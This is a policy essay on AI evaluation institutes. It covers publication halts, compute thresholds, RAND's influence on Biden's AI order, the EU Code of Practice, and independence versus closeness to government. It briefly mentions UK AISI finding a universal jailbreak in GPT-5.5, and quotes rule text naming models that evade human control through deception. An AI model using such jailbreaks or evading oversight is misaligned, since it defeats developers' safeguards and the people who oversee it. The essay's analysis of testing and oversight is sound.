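The June instruction may not have caused the omission of censorship. The center's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro came out a month before the instruction, and censorship isn't among the subjects that The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* lists for it. A small team could also have dropped the subject to save time. The omission is still odd, because the center's mandate includes assessing malign foreign influence.

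Reports on American models had become rare long before the halt. The center seems to have published no full evaluation of an American model since the joint tests of 2024, and the GLM-5.2 report includes American models only for comparison. By May 2026 the center claimed more than 40 completed evaluations, while the table lists five published by then. If the center's count starts in 2024, roughly seven in eight evaluations were unpublished before the halt.

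None of the first three reasons for withholding work explains the halt well. State secrecy is a weak formal basis because the center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. Trade secrets can't explain a halt that also covered open-weight models. An information hazard is a plausible reason to withhold cyber results, but the center published cyber results in July without any on censorship, a much safer subject. The AI Action Plan also directs the center to publish evaluations of frontier Chinese models, so a complete halt contradicted Trump's own policy.

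The halt therefore looks mostly like a dispute over who controls evaluation, with a real security concern behind it. An earlier episode supports this reading. In May, according to the Journal, the White House told the center to take down its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI until the executive order was complete. The announcement is missing from a June 4 list of the center's news on NIST's website. It covered partnerships and contained no test results that an attacker could use.

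### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The case for secrecy is strongest before a flaw is fixed. If testers publish a way around a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed it, anyone can use it. Companies also give testers unreleased models partly because they trust them to keep the details private.

Test questions also need to stay private, because developers could train their models on them. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. On a software test that the center created, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A private test is harder to prepare for, so it can expose exaggerated claims like this one.

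The case for withholding overall scores is much weaker. A criminal could use Kimi K3's results to choose which free model to download, but could also find out by trying a few. A hospital that wants to know whether such a model could break into its network can't easily run that test itself, so it gains more from publication than the criminal does.

If testers don't publish, outsiders can't check their work. The center's May report placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder compared this with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap stayed roughly constant. The two measures use different tests, so the comparison doesn't prove the center wrong. But a policymaker who heard only the center's finding could have become too confident that American models were pulling ahead.

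Publication also reveals smaller discrepancies. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks on software flaws, in the center's own report and 24% in the joint report six days later. A change of settings could explain the difference, and researchers can ask about it only because both figures are public.

Secrecy can also lead to duplicated work. In June, some officials complained that the executive order had assigned a new group work the center was already doing. If the new group's methods are classified and the center's results stay private, a university team could spend a year on a question that both have answered.

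The loss of public trust is harder to measure. In August 2026, after the export controls on Anthropic, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to restrict access to advanced models. They warned that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The administration had also prepared a voluntary framework for testing models, but hadn't disclosed its contents or who had seen it. Customers could better predict future restrictions if they could read the evidence for earlier ones, even if they disagreed with those decisions.

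The Associated Press contrasts this secrecy with car safety, where American government researchers share crash test data with the public. This data is easier to publish because nobody can use it to make cars crash more often. The comparison works better for tests of whether a model follows instructions reliably than for tests of whether it can design a weapon.

### Between full publication and silence

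Testers can also publish part of their work. The GLM-5.2 report combines public benchmarks, which other researchers can rerun, with private tests, which include 30 malicious cyber requests and a set of sensitive biology questions. For each private test, the center published the results and a short description. This gives attackers very little useful information, but readers have to trust the center's choice of questions and its grading on the most dangerous subjects.

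Leaving models' names out of published test results, as UK AISI did in 2024, protects developers more than the public. It may persuade a reluctant company to take part in testing, and readers can still learn about problems across the industry. But a company whose model did badly faces no pressure from customers to fix it.

Delayed release works well if the delay has an end date. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, so both sides know how long they have. The June halt, by contrast, was to last while officials implemented the executive order, which could have taken six weeks or a year.

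Another option is to put sensitive material in a classified annex, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) did in its November 2026 report on Chinese AI models. Readers with clearance can check whether the annex supports the public findings, but others can't tell how much of the argument depends on it. One public finding is that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Outside researchers would particularly want to test this claim, but they would need the details to do so.

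Sharing with vetted readers would help more with replication if some of them don't have a security clearance. A university team could sign a confidentiality agreement, rerun the center's private tests and publish only whether it got the same results. But an agency won't convince its critics if it picks only friendly researchers.

All these options would be harder to abuse if an agency had to set a release date for each evaluation when it finished the testing. An official who wanted to postpone the release would have to give a reason and a new date in writing. Officials could still withhold dangerous details, and the testers would at least have a stated reason to argue against.

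## How research reaches rules and decisions

Officials may quote a public result in a document, copy part of it into a rule, or make a different decision because of it, and these uses are easy to confuse.

### Citation, adoption and changed decisions

A citation shows only that someone found the research worth mentioning. When the British prime minister quoted the letter from UK AISI's directors in November 2026, for example, he may have changed a policy because of it or used it to support a view he already held.

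A rule adopts research when it uses some of the research's content, such as a number, a definition or a test. Readers can often check this by comparing the two texts. A rule can adopt research without citing it, so counting citations misses some of the most useful work.

A changed decision is the hardest effect of research to show, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the research. Suppose five organizations recommend the same reporting rule and a government adopts it. The government would probably have adopted the rule if any one of them had stayed silent, but it might not have if all five had. None of the organizations can therefore prove that its own report made the difference.

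Organizations have a reason to publicize their successes and leave out the recommendations that were not adopted. Their opponents can also exaggerate the organizations' influence, because a rule looks more suspicious if a little-known group seems to have written it.

### The 10^26 threshold

The figure of 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 order on AI has an unusually clear history. On June 22, 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, asked a House committee to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold for training runs. This seems to be the first public proposal of that number.

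In July, 24 people from think tanks, universities and companies published a longer proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It called for developers of the most capable models to register with regulators and report to them. It suggested starting with models that took a very large amount of computing power to train, and an appendix also gave 10^26 operations as an example.

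Later that month, three researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, answered a White House consultation. *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023) recommended technical thresholds for frontier models and proposed computing power as a simple measure. They warned that better algorithms would make such thresholds less reliable over time. Fist also co-wrote the earlier proposal with 23 others, so the two documents are not fully independent.

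On September 19, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, repeated the figure of 10^26 operations to a Senate subcommittee. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) described it as several times more than any earlier AI system had needed. Biden signed the order 41 days later. The table compares the order's text (Federal Register, 2023) with the earlier proposals.

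| Subject | Earlier proposals | The order |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Matheny and Alstott: ">10^26 operations" | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" |
| Weapons | Anderljung and colleagues: "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize" biological or chemical weapons | "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" them |
| Loss of control | Anderljung and colleagues: "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
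| Disinformation | Anderljung and colleagues: one of four examples of dangerous capabilities | Not among the examples in the definition |
| Computing clusters | Matheny: 1,000 chips; Alstott: 10,000 chips | 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking |

The wording on loss of control is the best evidence of borrowing, because two drafters would be unlikely to choose "through means of deception" independently. But for the cluster threshold, the White House evidently did its own calculation or took advice from someone else. A leading chip in 2023 could do roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the threshold of 10^20 corresponds to about 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's figure. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

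*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10^26-operation threshold arbitrary. That is fair for the exact value, but there was a reason for its rough size. The threshold was about four and a half times the paper's cited estimate for GPT-4, 2.2 × 10^25 operations, so it would cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that no model had officially reached it by July 2024.

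The research therefore clearly reached the order, but it is less clear that any one organization changed the decision. Several groups recommended thresholds that summer, so the White House would probably have used a threshold even without RAND, though perhaps with a different number.

In December 2023, European negotiators agreed on a threshold for the EU AI Act of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act also counts computing power used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), while the American order left this unclear, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

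*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which a GovAI fellow worked on, estimates that about 30 public models exceeded the European threshold in April 2025 and only two exceeded the American one. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81. Researchers supplied the method, but politicians had to decide how many models to regulate. Ansari mentions a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. The Act lets the Commission update the threshold but doesn't include a formula for doing so.

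Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later reused its wording. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that used a training cost of $100 million as a threshold, and then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), discusses both the American and the European compute thresholds and warns that any threshold imposes a sharp cutoff on risks that vary gradually. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the same number of "integer or floating-point operations" as Biden's order.

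### The dispute over RAND's part

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in writing the order. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, repeated the charge in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. According to Cruz's summary of the Politico reports, Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" drafts, especially for the section on safety and security. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order.

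The critics also objected to RAND's funding and connections. VentureBeat, drawing on Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritizes preventing catastrophes. Critics think this focus on catastrophes distracts from current harms such as bias. Matheny and Alstott had worked together in Biden's White House before joining RAND, and Matheny sat on a trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Cruz argued that the order would protect established AI companies from competition.

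A RAND spokesperson replied that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Sella Nevo, who then ran a small RAND center on biological threats and new technologies, told VentureBeat that the Politico article had a "conspiratorial tone". He said RAND had advised policymakers for decades and that this "is literally what we do." He added that he and his center had not known about the order.

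Nevo's denial covers only his own center, and the comparison of texts supports the claim that RAND influenced the order. But RAND had made its main proposals in public hearings, where anyone could object to them. The more reasonable complaint is that the public couldn't see what RAND had drafted or who else had offered text.

The evidence about money is weaker. According to Open Philanthropy, RAND received $10.5 million of the total in October 2023, after both Matheny and Alstott had testified. That gift can't have paid for their testimony, though Matheny may have expected the money.

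Some critics questioned the research itself. In December 2023 the House science committee complained to NIST that organizations often described speculative risks without evidence, and linked to a RAND study of AI and biological attacks, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). Alstott had told the Senate that existing models could help people carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which teams planned such attacks with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The result applied only to the models of the time, but it suggests that Alstott's warning went further than the evidence.

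### The power to hold back a model

Cruz claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's proposals. The order covered several of the same subjects but often required much less. For example, Alstott wanted companies to protect the most advanced models from theft, while the order required them to report what protection they had. Heim and Koessler argue that this reporting requirement still put pressure on companies, because one with poor security would look irresponsible to the government.

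Alstott's most ambitious proposal was an independent assessment of each frontier model before, during and after training. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Assessors could hold back a model they found insufficiently safe until the developer had fixed the problems. The order gave no one this power and relied on companies to report the results of their own tests.

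RAND's position can't explain this, because the White House used a number from the same testimony. Similar ideas from other organizations had no more success. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licenses for frontier models, and Fist and colleagues wanted a regulator that could enforce minimum standards.

The content is a better explanation. The order relied on the Defense Production Act to demand information from companies, but a power to stop a release would probably have needed a new law. That seems to be why Fist and colleagues addressed their proposal for a regulator to Congress. In Europe, where legislators passed a law, the AI Office can cut off a company's access to the market.

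Timing might still have mattered, since Congress was not close to passing an AI law in 2023. The politics changed in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration, worried about national security, was about to embrace the kind of oversight it had opposed. But according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks persuaded Trump to drop an order that would have regulated frontier models, and he later issued a weaker one.

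The new order uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, rather than computing power, to decide which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a 2023 consultation reply, Fist and colleagues had recommended that the government combine thresholds with tests of individual models, but the new models' hacking skills probably did more to persuade officials. The order left out the proposed power to hold back a model, despite the proposal's better timing. The proposal's cost to companies and its need for a new law probably explain the omission better than its timing or RAND's involvement.

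### RAND's security levels

RAND's first report on protecting model weights, by Nevo, Alstott and others, came out in autumn 2023, and the full version followed in May 2024. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls.

The full report has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 5 should withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. A company can therefore decide which attackers it needs to stop before choosing its locks and software.

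Biden's order also asked how companies protected their weights. Nevo said RAND's report should not get credit for this, because companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House on weight security months before the report came out.

Later documents used RAND's levels. In February 2025 Google DeepMind updated its safety framework and used them to describe how much security a model needs once it reaches certain capabilities. In March the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply with the AI Act, set companies a target of "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" (SL3 is level 3).

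Under the final Code of July 2025, each company sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers. These are roughly the attackers in RAND's level 3, but the measure no longer names RAND, so someone who read only the final version could miss the connection. The drafters may have wanted a rule that would outlast one report, or companies may have asked for more flexibility.

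Google DeepMind would probably have needed a scale like RAND's anyway, so the case that RAND's work changed the company's decision is moderate. RAND's scale saved companies and regulators from inventing their own, and a shared scale makes their promises easier to compare.

### The experts who wrote the Code of Practice

Researchers can also write policy directly, as some did with the Code. The AI Act set out broad duties, such as assessing systemic risks, and left the details to the Code. In September 2024 the AI Office opened the drafting to almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other groups. Thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, chaired the working groups and wrote the text.

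Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald each chaired a group on systemic risk, and both later joined the AI Office's scientific panel. Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Marta Ziosi of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative were vice-chairs, so a think tank and a university group that had published on such rules could help write one.

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They delivered the final version on July 10, 2025, about two months after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission and the member states approved it on August 1. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

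In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts and continued monitoring after release, and that chapter of the Code contains a version of each. The AI Act already required some of this, so the basic duties did not originate in the Code. The experts who drafted the Code had more influence over the details, such as when a company needs an outside evaluator.

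The drafts are also unusually good evidence of what changed, because readers can compare one version with the next. But readers can't easily tell who asked for a change, since a company and an academic may have wanted the same sentence removed for opposite reasons.

### UK AISI's findings and software

UK AISI has less influence on legal wording but can sometimes affect a company's decisions within days. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak. This is fairly strong evidence that the testing changed OpenAI's decision, because the company had little reason to fix a weakness it didn't know about, although another tester might have found it later. The effect of the final fix is uncertain.

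Companies also list such findings in their system cards. These cards are partly public relations, so a specific fix deserves more weight than a general acknowledgment of the institute's help.

The institute's Inspect software spreads more widely because anyone can use it without an agreement. The international network and Shanghai AI Laboratory have both run tests with it. METR has moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which is a clearer change than a new institute picking Inspect as its first tool.

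An institute that uses Inspect can run its own questions on the software and draw its own conclusions, so using it does not commit a government to any British policy. But the institute is more likely to record results in a form that others can compare, and it can easily add tests that UK AISI has already written.

### Which homes have which routes

These cases involve five routes from research to decisions. The table lists the homes that seem to have the best access to each.

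| Route | Homes with the best access | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff moving into government | Think tanks, universities, evaluation nonprofits | Matheny's move from Georgetown to the White House |
| Formal consultation | Open to all; easiest for think tanks with policy staff | CNAS's reply to the White House |
| Commissioned advice | Universities, large think tanks, Chinese state-affiliated institutes | The Code of Practice and California's expert report |
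| Shared tools | Government institutes and evaluation nonprofits | Inspect |
| Personal contact | Senior government staff, company leaders, well-connected think tanks | Jade Leung's work as the British prime minister's adviser |

People who move into government can influence many decisions, including some that nobody expected when hiring them. Matheny founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

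Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China while on loan from CSET to the White House. Critics saw a conflict of interest because CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The loan shows how expertise from CSET reached the White House, but not that a donor chose the policy.

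Formal consultation is fairer, because unknown researchers can reply, and published replies leave a record. But officials choose the questions and don't have to act on the answers. MIRI commented on the US institute's draft guidance through such a consultation, though MIRI's call for a halt was outside the guidance's scope.

Commissioned advice gives researchers more control over the wording. A professor who chairs a working group can put a definition straight into a draft, whereas a published paper can influence the draft only if a drafter reads it. Chinese state-affiliated institutes often have this kind of access. For example, the internet regulator's own research bodies helped draft the latest AI Safety Governance Framework. Bucknall counts the EU Code and California's working group among the ways for governments to draw on outside expertise. In both cases, officials had already decided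 to act and needed help with the details.

Workshops mostly provide contacts with institute staff, who still have to take a result to a minister or a developer. Company leaders often don't need such intermediaries. If the reports about the 2026 order are right, a few conversations with the president changed it more than any published study did, and the public has no transcript of them to compare with the final text.

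## Closeness to decision-makers and independence from them

Researchers who work near a minister or a president can often influence a decision quickly through personal contact, but they depend on that person's goodwill. Closeness and independence each have several parts, and an organization can gain on one part without losing on the others, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

### The parts of independence

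The rules for dismissing the head of a research body probably matter more than the rules for appointing one. Most governments will appoint someone they like, but that person may later have to give them bad news. If each unwelcome report carried a 10% chance of dismissal, a director who published five would have about a 41% chance of losing the job, so a cautious director would publish fewer. The choice of head also affects recruitment, as Petropoulos and Reddel argued about the EU AI Office.

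A budget's duration can matter as much as its size. The US institute's budget stayed the same for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, but the institute still had to wait for Congress to fund it each year. A team with five years of guaranteed money can start long projects and is less likely to lose funding after an unpopular finding.

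One party can control what a team studies while another controls what it publishes. A team that is free to study any topic but cannot publish its findings has little independence visible to the public.

Relying on developers for models mostly affects testers' independence from companies. Even if a law completely protected testers from ministers, a developer they had embarrassed could still cut off their access to unreleased models.

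### The parts of closeness

The reporting line determines how many people stand between a researcher and the decision-maker, and each of them can delay or soften a finding. Security clearances determine which evidence the researcher can see and which meetings they can attend. A researcher who works down the corridor from an official may hear about a question weeks before anyone writes it down.

Officials can also have a duty to respond, such as the EU AI Office's two-week deadline for dealing with its scientific panel's alerts.

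Some forms of closeness give officials power over researchers. A government can withdraw a clearance, and a manager can assign different work. A duty to respond is unusual because it binds officials without giving them control over the research.

### The case for closeness

Outsiders struggle to guess what officials need to know. Suppose a minister has to decide by Friday whether to warn hospitals about a model that comes out on Monday. A tester who meets with the minister can ask which hospital systems are the concern and run the relevant test overnight. A university team may hear about the question only after the decision.

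Some questions also require secret evidence. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argued in November 2026 that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This is a good argument for using testers with clearances, but they don't all have to be government employees. RAND, a private organization, has long done classified work for the US government.

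Closeness is probably most valuable in a crisis. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A secretary with this power would need advice within hours from someone they already trusted, and a scientist they had never met would have trouble reaching them, even with better evidence.

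### The case for distance

Independence from the government makes findings more credible to people who distrust it. An administration that promotes American AI companies and also tests their models has a conflict of interest, and a hospital abroad can't easily tell whether a favorable result reflects the model or the policy of promoting those companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

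Distance from decision-makers also helps work continue when governments change. Obernolte, a Republican, made this argument in January 2026, saying that the US institute had kept many of the same functions under both presidents and that it would be "unhealthy" for every administration to create a new agency (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). Continuity matters because a test shows a trend only if someone repeats it for years, and a reorganization gives the people who know how to run the test a reason to leave.

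Researchers at a distance from decision-makers should also find it easier to report bad news. UK AISI's directors wrote frankly to the prime minister about the limits of safety techniques, which suggests that closeness doesn't always prevent such reports. But that bad news was about the technology, and it would be harder to report that the prime minister's own AI policy had failed.

Closeness to decision-makers can also change what researchers study, even when no one censors their reports. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Researchers may move towards security work simply because officials are more willing to meet with them about it.

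The right balance between closeness and independence depends on what the research is for. A private warning before a launch is useful only if it reaches the right official in time. A public comparison of models can wait a few weeks, but it is of little use if readers suspect that a politician approved the scores.

### Applying both cases to the American move

If the press reports are right, moving three senior officials from the US institute, CAISI, to the White House changes whom they report to and where they work. It gives them little new access to classified material, because the institute could already work with it, and it doesn't oblige anyone to respond to the institute's findings.

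The best argument for moving CAISSI officials to the White House is speed. CAISSI has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Trump's June order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. If officials spend a week passing questions between the Commerce Department and the White House, they lose almost a quarter of that time.

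The crisis argument is weaker because the new line depends on two people, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, and Cairncross is leaving. The Super Intelligence Force now coordinates federal AI policy, so the institute's staff may be close to the wrong people in a crisis.

The main drawback is reduced credibility. Cairncross reportedly helped to impose the June publication halt, so readers have a specific reason to wonder whether the White House is holding back a report. Staff who answer informally to Kratsios may also have to adjust their work each time his priorities change. In January he wanted the institute to focus on standards, but in July he told Obernolte that it needed more resources to recruit people for testing.

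The case for distance is stronger here, mainly because the arrangement is informal. A published order could keep the short reporting line while leaving decisions about release to NIST. Congress may ask for such an order. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, predicts questions about how the changes in leadership and staff have affected the institute's capacity and independence.

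### Putting the institute into law

If a statute set the institute's purpose, a commerce secretary could not rewrite it in a press release. On June 18, 2026, Obernolte and four co-sponsors introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363. The bill would establish the institute by law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The table shows the bill's terms as introduced.

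| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Head | The commerce secretary appoints the director, with no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
| Budget | Up to $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032; the law expires five years after enactment |
| Topics | A list of duties, including tests of American and adversary models; the director can add others |
| Publication | The director may publish evaluations but doesn't have to |
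| Models | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Reporting line | A seat in White House discussions of AI policy between agencies; direct advice to the National Security Council and the science and technology office |
| Clearances | Power to run classified evaluations |
| Location | Stays at NIST; the secretary may study moving it within the department |
| Duty to respond | None |

The bill would give the director, in writing, much of the closeness to decision-makers that the October move offers, without relocating anyone. It would also make the institute harder to abolish. But the secretary could still fire the director, and only the director's discretion would protect publication. If the White House wanted another halt, it could ask the secretary to appoint a more cooperative director.

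The funding is also uncertain, because the bill only authorizes spending and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. At $250,000 per employee, $20 million would cover 80 people and leave nothing for computing. The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. That would make some jobs much more attractive, but the center would still be smaller than UK AISI.

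The confidentiality clause may cause the most trouble. The center could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. It is unclear whether this covers the results of tests on a model the developer supplied. If it does, companies could block the publication of bad results. The clause could also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, because a commerce secretary who wanted to suspend a dangerous model might be unable to rely on the center's evidence.

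The House science committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25. It first adopted a substitute text, which it describes as making "conforming and technical changes", and amendments on AI agents, research into how models work, and trends in automated AI research. None of the amendments it lists concerns the director's tenure or publication. Obernolte proposed raising the budget to $100 million and removing the limit on experts, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

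The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte said it could be combined with related bills for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January.

The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on November 24 that Obernolte still hoped to pass AI legislation before the new House meets on January 3. The report describes a center funded at $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* gives the same terms for the broader draft that he and Trahan released in June, so he may be trying to pass the whole package.

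If H.R. 9363 doesn't become law before this Congress ends, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Its chances could still be decent. Zoe Lofgren, the Democrat expected to lead the science committee, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, and Kratsios has endorsed putting the institute into law.

A new version might also leave the administration less freedom. Lofgren wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026). She was talking about science funding in general, but lawmakers could be as prescriptive about publication, for example by requiring the center to release each evaluation within 60 days unless the director gives a written reason. Trump could veto such a bill, and Democrats would need roughly 31 Republican votes in the House and 11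 in the Senate to override him.

### Fixed-term panels

A fixed term lets an expert criticize the government without immediately losing the position. But if the government can renew the term, as the European Commission can for its scientific panel, a member who wants to stay still has a reason to please it. A longer, non-renewable term would protect members better.

If terms are short, a single government could replace most of a panel. On a panel of 20 people whose terms end at evenly spaced intervals, a government in office for four years appoints 16 members if terms last five years, but only 8 if they last ten.

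Politics can still influence who is selected for a fixed term, as with the national quotas on the EU's panel. Part-time experts may also lack the time, money and information to investigate anything.

A board's rules can also help protect its choice of cases from political pressure. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House Republican's bill, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board would need a majority vote and published criteria to open an investigation, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. These rules would make it harder for one official to start a politically motivated investigation, but a majority could still avoid an embarrassing case.

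### Outside bodies and multiple funders

A government can also give a long contract to an outside organization, as it does with RAND's federally funded research centers. Officials can't fire or reassign the researchers, and civil service pay scales don't apply. Federal rules limit each agreement to five years but allow renewals. The arrangement protects researchers from daily interference and gives them time for slow projects. The government still chooses many of the questions and can restrict publication, and researchers may become more cautious as renewal approaches.

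The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would require large developers to hire licensed auditors, who would report their audits to the center, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This keeps politicians further from the audit but makes the auditor depend on the company it examines. An auditor known for harsh reports might struggle to find clients. The center could counter this by refusing to license lenient auditors, if it were independent enough to do so.

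Having several funders makes a team less vulnerable to losing one of them. If one of four equal donors leaves, the team loses a quarter of its budget, whereas a team that loses its only donor may have to close. This protection is weaker if the donors think alike. RAND and GovAI, for example, share two donors, who could both lose interest in a subject at the same time.

Several government departments could share the cost of an institute in the same way, but each would probably want a say in its work, a problem that has already slowed Japan's institute.

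### Three bodies compared

The table rates UK AISI, the US institute and the EU scientific panel as they stood in late November 2026. A higher rating means more independence in the first five rows and more closeness in the last four.

| Part | UK AISI | US institute (CAISSI) | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Medium: government appoints the directors, but civil service rules limit dismissal | Low: the administration chooses and removes directors | Medium: the Commission chooses members for renewable two-year terms |
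| Budget | Medium: a multi-year commitment that ministers can revise | Low: $10 million, decided yearly | Low: the Commission supplies the secretariat and pays for tasks |
| Topics | Medium: government influences priorities, researchers choose questions | Low: the commerce secretary set the tasks | Medium: members can start alerts, but the AI Office requests other work |
| Publication | Medium: often names models, but the terms with developers are private | Low: White House officials reportedly imposed a halt | Low: strict confidentiality and no clear duty to publish alerts |
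| Supply of models | Low: voluntary agreements | Low: voluntary agreements | Medium: the AI Office can compel companies, but the panel has to go through it |
| Reporting line | High: the prime minister reads the directors' advice | Medium: reported informal line to the White House | Medium: formal alerts to the AI Office |
| Clearances | High: all recruits need at least basic clearance | High: access to classified facilities and specialists | Low: members sign confidentiality declarations, which are not clearances |
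| Location | High: part of the prime minister's department | Medium: at NIST, with a reported move of three officials | Low: members work at their own institutions |
| Duty to respond | Low: no published duty | Low: no published duty | Medium: a two-week deadline, but the AI Office can close the alert |

The ratings shouldn't be added up, because one weak part can cancel out several strong ones. The panel's freedom to start an alert, for example, is less useful if its members can't get the documents they need.

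Some of the ratings are debatable. The US institute published again in July, so one could rate it medium on publication. It gets a low rating because officials were able to stop its work without a published rule and presumably could again. Its low rating for the supply of models applies to unreleased American models, since it can download many Chinese models itself.

UK AISI's medium ratings depend largely on custom and ministers' goodwill. No statute protects its budget, its right to publish or its place in government. It has kept more independence in practice than the US institute, though its legal protection is hardly any stronger. Ministers could easily improve this by adopting a deadline like the EU's. They would have to answer a serious warning from UK AISI within two weeks and publish their answer where security allowed.
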